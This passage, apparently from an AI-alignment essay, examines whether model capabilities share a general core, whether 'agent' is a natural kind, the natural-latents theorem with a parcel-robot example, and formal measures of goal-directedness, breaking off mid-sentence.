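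Epoch's own data slightly support the contingent world. Their second component gives high weight to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest, including GPT-5, are all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. However, the component is barely distinguishable from what random data would produce, and Epoch calls the evidence weak.

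### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

An experiment that trains a model on one subject and tests it on others can give better evidence of whether abilities share a common core than a table of scores can. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the final answer.

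In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had failed to carry their gains over to other fields. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. With reinforcement learning, its average rose from 30% to about 51% on four other reasoning tests, including coding and planning, and from 46% to 53% on four tests that need little reasoning. When they instead trained it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell to 21%. So reinforcement learning on mathematics seemed to strengthen something general, although the effect of training on mathematics depended heavily on the method.

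In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about whether gains carry over to other fields. They compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Training in mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but models trained on either or both gained nothing on average in law, finance and medicine. Results varied widely between models. One coding model with seven billion parameters gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields, while a larger version gained about 25 points in coding and 24 in other fields.

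In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues returned to the question with mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' dataset. They trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives scores in per cent before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
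|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Recognising false content (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The planning scores are a reason for caution about the largest gains. Both teams started from the same Qwen model and got almost the same results after training, but one measured 10.7% before training and the other 54.3%. A model that has only been pretrained often produces the right answer in a form that the marking program can't read. A gain of 55 points may therefore come largely from learning to put answers in the right form, which is useful but isn't a new ability to plan. The two teams also disagree about whether Qwen got better or worse at following instructions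 and recognising false content. The training that improved Qwen's planning made Gemma's worse.

Other work adds to the disagreement. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with puzzles but often lowers coding scores. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds marginal gains in coding and, among larger models, worse performance on logic puzzles. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, coding and science benefit most from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables benefit little. The study notes that the last three are less well represented in the text models first learn from. This pattern would make sense if reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills a model already has.

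Cheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 solutions Qwen generated before training with 16 it generated afterward. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier ones, though the model may have used such strategies before training, but too rarely to appear in 16 solutions.

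In one mathematical account, a model first picks a strategy from a shared library and then carries it out. In an idealised limit, training keeps only the strategies that worked most often on related training problems and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If *S* is the set of strategies that survive, *V* is the set that would work on a new problem, and *p* gives the probabilities before training, then the trained model picks a working strategy with probability *p*(*S* ∩ *V*)/*p*(*S*).

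Suppose a model facing a new problem tries algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% of the time and drawing a diagram 20% of the time. Training then eliminates diagrams and leaves the ratio of algebra to search unchanged. The chance of picking search rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, so the model does better on problems that only search can solve. It also loses its 20% chance of solving problems that need a diagram. The same training can therefore improve a model in one field and damage it in another, without adding or removing any general ability.

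A defender of the simple core can reply that all these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, and started from models already trained on a large part of the internet. If pretraining had already built the core, a few hundred steps of training on mathematics would not add much to it. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer cite transfer from reinforcement learning as evidence for the core. Epoch also raises the possibility that developers can keep improving models on every benchmark by collecting training data for everything, in which case they would have to pay for each gain separately.

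### Unfamiliar environments

Tests unlike anything in the training data would help to answer this question. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, places a system in small interactive games without instructions, so it must work out both the rules and the aim by acting. People can solve all the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* originally reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision reported 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Hu and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous generation, had scored 100% on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition. This contrast is hard to explain if both kinds of problem depend on a single general ability.

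The gap then closed quickly. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The March scores were therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But training on similar games would also be expected to raise scores quickly, and we can't tell from the scores whether that or a general improvement caused the rise.

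Astra's results also depended heavily on the harness, the software that feeds observations to a model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. The 37-point difference therefore came from the harness rather than the model's weights. This fits Ngo's suggestion that keeping track of a long task is a separate ability from reasoning well at any moment. A system that reasons well enough may therefore fail such a test because of poor memory.

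### Short explanations that training did not find

Researchers can also look for a common method inside a model. Arithmetic is a good test case because the procedure for addition taught in school is short and works for numbers of any length. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, found that language models instead solve arithmetic problems with "a bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to particular numerical patterns and raise the probability of answers that fit them. For example, one neuron favours results between 4 and 6, and the outputs it promotes most include "5", "05" and "005".

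None of these rules can do a sum alone. But if one neuron favours results between 150 and 160, another favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers ending in 4, then all three favour 154. Enough overlapping rules will usually single out the right answer.

This is evidence against the idea that training reliably finds the shortest general method, even in a subject where one exists. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's own account, since he expects hard problems to favour sets of overlapping patterns. A model can also follow the school method by writing out a long sum step by step, while still using heuristics for each step. But then the generality would come partly from a procedure that people invented and the model learned from its training text.

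Planetary motion is a harder case for the simple core. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of orbits, and Newton's law of gravitation explains them with one formula, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula also explains tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

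Accurate predictions can't settle that question, because a network that is only good at fitting curves can make them too. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised an "inductive bias probe", which tests how a trained network extrapolates from a small amount of data on a new task. A network that had absorbed Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in line with the gravitational forces, but theirs did not. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that their network predicted orbits very accurately, but that gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations, even with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens. The probe produced a similar result on Othello, where the network extrapolated according to which moves were legal next.

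Newton's law is one of the best examples of a short explanation that covers many cases, yet here training produced excellent predictions without it. Training tested only positions, however, and a broader task might have required the law. *From Kepler to Newton* examines why the forces failed to emerge and argues that a network's inductive biases guide which world model it learns. If so, networks may still be capable of finding deep explanations, but the result suggests that accuracy and large amounts of data are not always enough to make them do so.

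Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on the probe did better when trained further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure. This supports Yudkowsky's side, because it shows that deep patterns carry over to new problems when a model has them. These experiments support that part of the simple-core argument best, while the claim that training will reliably find such patterns is doubtful.

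The evidence from present systems therefore fits a large stock of partly shared skills, which grows with scale and data, better than it fits a single mechanism behind all of them. If proponents of a common core reply that current models are still mostly shallow, as Yudkowsky said of GPT-3, they cannot also cite the models' broad competence as evidence that training has built the core. Whatever structure produced these scores, the benchmarks measured whether a model could solve problems it was given, so a model could get the top score on all of them without pursuing anything after the test.

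## Are agents a natural kind, and can the idea be made exact?

Tests of ability can't show whether mice, generals and companies belong to a single category, or whether a capable model belongs in it too. Whether the category exists matters for both claims in this debate. The representation claim is more plausible if many different learners would find "agent" a useful concept, and the structure claim is more plausible if the features of agents tend to occur together, so that a system with some of them probably has the rest.

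Philosophers disagree about what makes a category natural. We can compare their accounts by applying them to a thermostat, the sugar-seeking bacterium *E. coli*, a company and a chatbot.

### Properties that a cause holds together

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed his account of natural kinds with biology in mind, where strict definitions tend to fail. A tiger can be born white or lose a leg and still be a tiger. Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of properties that some cause usually keeps together. (Homeostasis is how a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady.) In tigers, common ancestry and interbreeding keep stripes, claws and a taste for meat together, but no single one of these is essential.

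For agents, the cluster might include sensing their surroundings, acting on what they sense, learning from mistakes, staying in working order, and reaching the same end by different routes. William James illustrated the last of these in 1890. Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, much as Romeo moves toward Juliet. A card in the way stops the filings, which stay pressed against it, but Romeo will climb a wall or find a way around it to reach Juliet.

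*E. coli* has a modest version of the cluster. It senses sugar, changes course and repairs itself, and natural selection explains why these abilities go together, since sensing sugar would be of little use to a cell that couldn't move. A thermostat also senses and acts, but it can't try another route or repair itself, and it has both abilities only because an engineer combined them. A company has nearly the whole cluster, including a memory in its files and staff whose job is to keep it solvent, but law, contracts and competition hold these features together rather than genes. Whether a company and a bacterium belong to one kind therefore depends on whether members of a kind must have the same cause behind their shared features or only the features themselves. At least one philosopher who builds on Boyd requires only that the cluster be stable, not that a causal mechanism hold it together,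 which makes it easier to include companies.

The chatbot is harder to classify. During a conversation it can suggest several ways to reach a goal and change its plan when one fails. But it does nothing to maintain itself, and a conversation usually leaves its weights unchanged. It learned its agent-like abilities largely from text written by people, who have the whole cluster of properties, and it may have picked up some of them without the others.

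People use clusters of traits to make inferences. An animal with a tiger's stripes probably has a tiger's teeth. Someone might similarly infer that an AI skilled at planning will probably also protect itself. That inference is sound only if something in training links planning to self-protection, as natural selection did in animals. The link usually proposed is that a system with a lasting goal will reason that it must keep operating to achieve it, but a planner may have no such goal.

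Some philosophers hold that agents are a natural kind. Sims (*The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*, 2019) argues that people pick out agents through an automatic mechanism before they can define the word, and that the adult concept refers to whatever that mechanism was picking out. "Water" works similarly, since people talked about water long before chemists found out what it was. On this view, the empirical sciences have to discover what agents are, and a definition can't settle whether a chatbot is one. Deery (2021) builds on Sims's view to argue that free will is a natural kind in Boyd's sense.

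The mechanism makes mistakes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers readily saw the shapes as characters with motives. Sims replies that even so, the cases the mechanism gets right could still determine what the concept refers to. He adds that the reaction to the film is indirectly reliable, because an agent made the film. One could say the same about a chatbot's text, which derives from what people wrote. But Sims's first reply works only if the correct cases have something in common. If they turned out to be of several kinds, as jade is, "agent" would cover more than one kind.

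### Patterns that serve many observers

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if the description contains some errors. It doesn't require a common cause. "It heads for the sugar" is far shorter than a record of each turn a bacterium makes, though it leaves out the turns' random directions. "It is defending its market share" can summarise thousands of decisions by a company's staff. For a thermostat, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is hardly shorter than "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees", so mentioning a desire gains nothing. "It is trying to fix the user's program" may summarise a long session with a chatbot well but be useless for predicting the next session.

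Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one preferring a simpler description with more errors, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right. So it matters how many observers would settle on the same pattern.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, makes that the test of a natural kind. The argument starts from a problem for realists, who think that nature has its own classification, independent of anyone's interests. Scientists' categories depend partly on their curiosity and needs, so on this view it would be a remarkable coincidence if those categories matched nature's. Success in prediction doesn't prove that they match. Franklin-Hall imagines one scientist who wants to explain every detail and puts almost every object in its own category, and another who notices only the coarsest patterns,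 and both succeed by their own standards.

The simplest alternative is to say that natural kinds are whatever categories serve our aims, but then three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would have been a natural kind if people had cared only about picking them out. Franklin-Hall avoids this result by requiring that a category serve actual inquirers well and also serve most "neighboring agents", inquirers whose interests and abilities differ somewhat from ours. On this view, natural kinds are bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to the same category, as liquid from all parts of a bottle flows through its neck.

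According to Franklin-Hall, two features of the world produce bottlenecks. First, properties cluster, so inquirers who care about different properties often end up with the same groups. Second, some things play a part in many larger systems. Neurons, for example, help explain so many kinds of behaviour that scientists with quite different interests would all need the category.

"Agent" looks like a category of this second sort. A hunter, a farmer protecting crops and a driver on a dark road all predict a deer better by asking what it is trying to do. Rivals, regulators and investors ask the same about a company. Treating *E. coli* as an agent helps an ecologist or someone trying to attract the cells to a trap, though a chemist studying one receptor can do without it. For thermostats, "feedback controller" would serve nearly everyone at least as well as "agent". Chatbots are the least settled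 case. A user may predict one well by treating it as wanting to help, while an engineer may do better by studying its training data, and it isn't yet clear whether the two will end up using the same categories.

The restriction to neighbours weakens the account's support for the representation claim, because an AI's abilities might differ greatly from ours. Franklin-Hall notes that even some scientific interests would lead to different groupings. An animal's dental wear, for instance, can be more like that of another species living in the same place than that of some members of its own. A learner that predicted at a much finer or coarser scale than people do might divide up agents in ways we would find strange. But no physical learner can track every molecule of a deer, so any learner that has to deal with deer needs some summary of what they will do.

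This kind of usefulness is probably enough for the alignment argument's representation claim, since a learner acquires a concept because it helps with prediction or control, whatever its metaphysical status. A division in nature that no learner had a use for would not support the claim. Even an arbitrary category can become useful once people rely on it. Franklin-Hall mentions the division of animals into pure and impure in Leviticus, which isn't a natural kind but would help someone predict what observant people eat. Similarly, people use the concept of an agent in courts, contracts and novels, so learning it would help a system predict them even if the concept corresponds to nothing deeper.

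Usefulness is not enough to support the structure claim. A kind can be natural even if other things don't tend to become instances of it. Gold is a natural kind, for example, but lead does not tend to turn into gold. An account like Boyd's could help, because it includes a cause that brings a kind's properties together, but someone would have to show that such a cause operates on trained systems.

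### Does agency depend on a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency without choosing a reference frame, which is a set of commitments about how to apply the concept. They take four properties from earlier definitions of agency and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

A system has the property called individuality if a boundary separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the environment. For a learning program, one could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change such things as the best available policy.

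An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird acts when it flaps its wings, but a wall doesn't act when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Formal methods for finding the source start from a list of causal variables, though, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of one such method, their test for agents, depends on which variables are listed.

Normativity, or having goals, is hard to define exactly because we can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always gives the same output has the goal of giving that output. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out uninformative answers like this, they have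 to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

A system is adaptive if its outputs respond to its inputs. A policy that turns left at red signs and right at green ones changes its behaviour as the signs change, but the rule it follows stays the same. Whether it adapts therefore depends on which changes one counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and say it still needs a formal proof. Their examples show convincingly that people who disagree about whether something is an agent may be using different frames. But their supporting claims are weaker than the conclusion. For example, they claim only that two plausible lists of variables sometimes lead to opposite answers about the source of action. There could still be many other cases in which every plausible list leads to the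 same answer.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A passenger on a train has one speed relative to the seat and another relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. The comparison makes agency seem more exact than it is, since physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for agency. Still, some frames are plainly better than others for prediction. Saying that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. They suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could guide the choice. If most useful frames gave the same result for mice, "agent" could be frame-dependent and still be a bottleneck in Franklin-Hall's sense.

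One writer on AI safety objects to the category for a different reason. He argues that human behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and that "agent" is a simplified description people apply to it. He thinks treating agency as a natural kind does harm because people then assume that a real agent maximises a utility function, treat every known agent as an imperfect version of this ideal, and expect AI systems to develop toward it.

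A commenter asked what standard "agency" had failed to meet and warned that the argument might rule out too much. The writer replied that a natural kind should have a clear boundary, or consist in a clear property that things have to some extent. Requiring a sharp boundary would exclude most biological kinds, including many species, which is the problem Boyd's clusters were meant to solve. The writer had listed species and temperature among other useful constructs, so his standard groups agency with well-established scientific concepts. The writer's warning still has force if agents are a kind in Boyd's sense, because members of a natural kind, such as tigers, need not be gradually turning into a perfect example of it.

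### Two conditions for a shared concept

To claim that different learners would arrive at the same concept, we need a way to compare the variables inside them, but learners that make the same predictions may work very differently. In practice, though, concepts seem to match rather well. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already narrowed down what a word might mean.

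The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that natural abstractions are common. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference entry, adds that the shared summaries are much smaller than the systems they describe and contain the information that matters far from those systems. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee that two learners' concepts match.

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the first 500 rolls and the next 500. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

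Mediation requires that the two parts be independent once one knows Λ:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

The two batches of rolls are related only through the die's bias, so someone who knows the exact bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

Redundancy requires that either part alone be enough to work out Λ:

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and which of four equally likely rooms someone is in has two. The die's bias approximately meets this condition, because either batch of 500 rolls gives a good estimate of it. So does the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are nearly independent.

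A variable can meet either condition without the other. A complete record of *X*₁ satisfies mediation, since someone who has the record learns nothing further about *X*₂ from *X*₁. But *X*₂ usually doesn't reveal the whole record, so redundancy fails. A constant satisfies redundancy trivially, but it fails mediation if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are dependent.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob. They assume that the two make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, agree on how to divide the observations into those two parts, and each have latent variables that satisfy mediation, which means the variables leave no connection between the parts unexplained. If Alice's variable is also redundant, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's variable. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out Alice's, however strangely Bob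 thinks.

Suppose that Bob's variable didn't determine Alice's, so that for some value of Bob's variable, Alice's could be either *a* or *b*. By redundancy, *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Alice's variable. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Bob's variable is fixed, so *X*₁ would sometimes imply *a* while *X*₂ implied *b*. That's impossible, because Alice's variable can't have two values at once. Bob's variable must therefore determine Alice's.

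Conversely, under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob may use the raw record of either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, so each of these must determine Alice's variable on its own, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in the labels of their values.

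Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate version matters more. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still share once one knows Bob's variable, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing one part. The uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after learning Bob's is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Small failures of the conditions therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly.

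The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variable contains the information in Alice's, but Bob can have that information without having her concept in any ordinary sense. If his variable is a recording of everything in *X*₁, for example, hers is a function of it, but he may never compute that function. Wentworth and Lorell offer a further argument, which they present as intuition rather than proof. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains the connection between the parts, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to store it instead of the whole recording. A learner that must cope with missing or faulty inputs also has a reason to track something it can recover from any of them.

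### A robot with four possible targets

The parcel robot shows how the conditions apply to a goal. Suppose the robot has the same target room for every parcel, but observers don't know which of four equally likely rooms it is. Each trip ends in the target room with probability 0.97 and in each of the other three with probability 0.01 (these numbers are invented). Given the target, the outcomes of the trips are independent.

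The target satisfies mediation exactly, because anyone who knows it learns nothing about the second trip from the first. It satisfies redundancy approximately. Before any trips, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the target. After one trip, the uncertainty is

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.24 bits

Suppose another learner predicts the trips equally well, and the trips are independent given its own latent variable. Here ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.24, so that variable leaves at most about 0.48 bits of uncertainty about the target. It must contain most of the same information as the target, even if nothing in it is labelled "target".

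Grouping observations tightens the bound, as Wentworth and Lorell note. If each part consists of three trips instead of one, the uncertainty after seeing one part falls to about 0.01 bits, and the bound to about 0.02. Grouping also helps with a less reliable robot. If each trip succeeds with a probability of only 0.7 and ends in each of the other rooms with probability 0.1, one trip leaves about 1.36 bits of uncertainty. The bound is then 2.7 bits, which is useless because there were only 2 bits of uncertainty to begin with. But with enough trips in each part, either part alone would identify the target almost perfectly. So frequent mistakes don't prevent a goal from being a natural latent, provided that all the trips have the same target.

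If the robot's habits are unrelated, no informative natural latent connects its trips from different rooms. Suppose it has a separate habit for each starting room, so that it always goes from the store room to the kitchen and from the lobby to the workshop. Someone who doesn't know these habits learns nothing about trips from the lobby by watching trips from the store room. A variable that could be determined from either kind of trip alone would have to be a constant, because two independent observations can't both determine anything that varies. Each habit is still a natural latent of repeated trips from its own room, so a learner watching this robot might form many small concepts but would have no use for the concept of an overall goal.

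A goal is therefore a natural latent only of a system that already behaves consistently across situations. The theorem assumes this consistency and can't explain why training would produce it, so it doesn't support the structure claim. It is relevant to the representation claim, because a learner surrounded by animals and people that behave consistently has a reason to represent their goals.

The conditions also don't distinguish between ways of producing the consistency. A planning robot and a robot with a complete table of habits would have the same natural latent if both took every parcel to the kitchen. James's iron filings would meet the conditions too. If someone hides a magnet under a tray and scatters filings over it, an observer can work out the magnet's position from any handful of filings, and once the position is known, one handful gives little information about another. The observations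 could separate Romeo from the filings only if they included what happens when something blocks the way.

The goal of one robot is also different from the general concept of a goal. For "agent" to be a natural latent, the observations would have to be of features such as planning, learning and self-protection across many different systems. Knowing that a system is an agent would have to account for the connections among these features, and each feature or small group of features would have to be enough to identify the system as an agent. This is close to a probabilistic version of Boyd's clusters, and chatbots raise the same problem for it. If a system can plan well without protecting itself, observers can't tell from planning alone that a system belongs to the cluster.

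### Critics and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the theory in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), two and a half years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper appeared. They separated the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that Wentworth's mathematics describes those abstractions correctly. Because the two are separate, the first could be true even if the mathematics failed, and evidence of similar concepts in different networks isn't evidence for the mathematics.

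Their objections were mostly about the mathematics. The theorems of the time concerned infinite limits, while real systems are finite. The results didn't cover how a learner encodes an abstraction, and the definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables. There had also been few experiments, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim. Wentworth agreed about finite systems and encoding, and admitted overstating at least one claim. He reported some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits.

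The main disagreement was over the choice of variables. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which favours grouping nearby parts of the world together. He argued that nobody would sensibly use a variable that combined five distant patches of space. One critic answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is reasonable even though it mixes the positions of all the particles.

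The 2025 paper deals with some of this. Its error bounds apply to finite systems, and it explicitly assumes that the two learners divide the observations in the same way. For agents, though, that assumption brings back the boundary problem that Abel and colleagues raise. An observer could divide data about a company by department, year or employee, and a variable that was a natural latent under one division might not be under another. The theorem still doesn't cover encoding.

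Another objection is that too many things satisfy the conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the idea, describes an art project in which Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies only the green ones and adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures, since either picture reveals them and they account for everything the pictures share. A reader objected that an arbitrary set of lines is hardly a natural concept. Another reader replied that the arbitrary part is the choice of pictures. If a whole school of painters copied the same lines, the lines would help to predict many other things, and a concept of them would be worth having. The theory's developers regard natural latents as a basic tool, which they hope to use to build richer structures that are closer to everyday concepts. One robot's target is like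 Alice's green lines, in that it would become an important concept only if many other facts depended on it.

No theorem in this work covers agents or values. Wentworth and Lorell's result could apply to an agent's behaviour if that behaviour meets the conditions, but their examples are an ideal gas, a loaded die, and a random process in which some features of the state change very slowly. In AXRP, Wentworth described a plan to use natural abstractions to understand agency, with bacteria and financial markets as cases. Extending the theorem to agents would require showing that the actions of a broad class of systems approximately satisfy mediation and redundancy, and specifying the division into parts under which they do. A result about human values would require showing the same for whatever people value, which is less likely to show up in every part of their behaviour than the robot's target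 is to show up in every trip.

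## When is "it is pursuing a goal" the best description of a system?

The parcel robot's target was part of the example, but with a real system, observers first have to decide whether to explain its behaviour by a goal. Dennett's answer is to assume that it has one and see how well that assumption predicts its behaviour. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The main alternative is the physical stance, in which the observer predicts the system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

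*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, even if they know nothing about bears' brains.

### Why a goal has to be simple

Predictive success alone is too weak a test, because anyone can invent a goal that fits a system's past behaviour perfectly. A broken thermostat with only one possible output could be said to have the goal of producing that output. For any robot, a utility function could assign 1 to the exact sequence of moves it made and 0 to every other sequence. Beliefs can be invented in the same way, so that a robot that never moves is behaving perfectly if it believes that any movement would cause a disaster.

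These explanations fit only because they copy the behaviour into the goal. The utility function is as long as the record it is supposed to explain, and it doesn't help predict the robot's next move. The usual remedy is to penalize goals with long descriptions, but a short description isn't enough. For example, few people would call a robot goal-directed if it just followed the rule "always turn left". A goal-based explanation is justified only if it does better than the best explanation without goals.

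### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It considers two hypotheses about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. The system may be a device, in which some rule maps inputs directly to outputs, or an agent, which usually picks the outputs that best serve some utility function. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals. One way to penalise complexity is to give each rule or goal a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write it down, so each extra bit halves the weight.

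Let *A* be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the agents, using these weights, and let *D* be the same average over all the devices. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Physics predicts how a stone falls better than assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its supposed goal take about the same few words to state. The third is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

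A high score on this test is weak evidence about what is inside a system. It is very natural to describe the Go network in terms of goals, for example, but the network only reacts to the current board. The test also could not distinguish the planning robot from the one with a complete table.

Orseau and colleagues applied a version of the calculation to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices were rules that reacted to the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to one. They still favoured an agent, by almost 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

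The results also depend on which hypotheses the observer allows. The calculation gave a 92% probability that a randomly moving triangle was a device, although neither hypothesis explained its movement well. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The calculation favoured a device when each agent had to keep a single goal, but overwhelmingly favoured an agent when agents could occasionally change goals.

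Another difficulty arises if the devices include every possible computer program. One such program is a general planner with a goal written into it, so the device hypothesis can imitate any agent with only a fixed penalty for the planner's length. The evidence for an agent can then never exceed that penalty, however purposeful the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost anything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a larger penalty on complex goals, with its size chosen by the observer.

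### Achievements that are hard to match

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that asks how hard it would be to do as well as the system does. Let π be the system's policy. It has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is a utility function *U* and a set of beliefs *B* such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility, given those beliefs, satisfies

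*C*(π′) ≥ *C*(*U*) + *K*(*B*) + *g*

*C* measures complexity, including description length, computing time and memory. *K*(*B*) is a penalty for the beliefs, which grows as they depart from a standard starting point. Suppose that stating the parcel robot's goal and beliefs takes 500 bits, and the simplest policy by this measure that delivers as many parcels takes 2,000 (the numbers are invented). Then *g* is 1,500. If someone instead invents a utility function that rewards exactly the moves this robot makes, stating the function takes about as many bits as the policy, and *g* falls to around zero.

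So a high score requires a simple goal that is hard to achieve, which rules out the robot that always turns left. Kosoy later found a version that uses description length alone, but no computer could run the policies that are perfect by that standard. Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy would have an essentially unique goal, but later came to think the formal statement was false, though a different version might hold. For now the measure is mainly useful as a definition, because finding the simplest policy that does equally well is rarely feasible.

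### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues offer a measure that is easier to compute, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They compare how well two models predict a system's decisions. One assumes that the system is optimising a given utility function with some degree of competence, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. In slightly simplified notation, a policy π has the following score for a utility function *U*:

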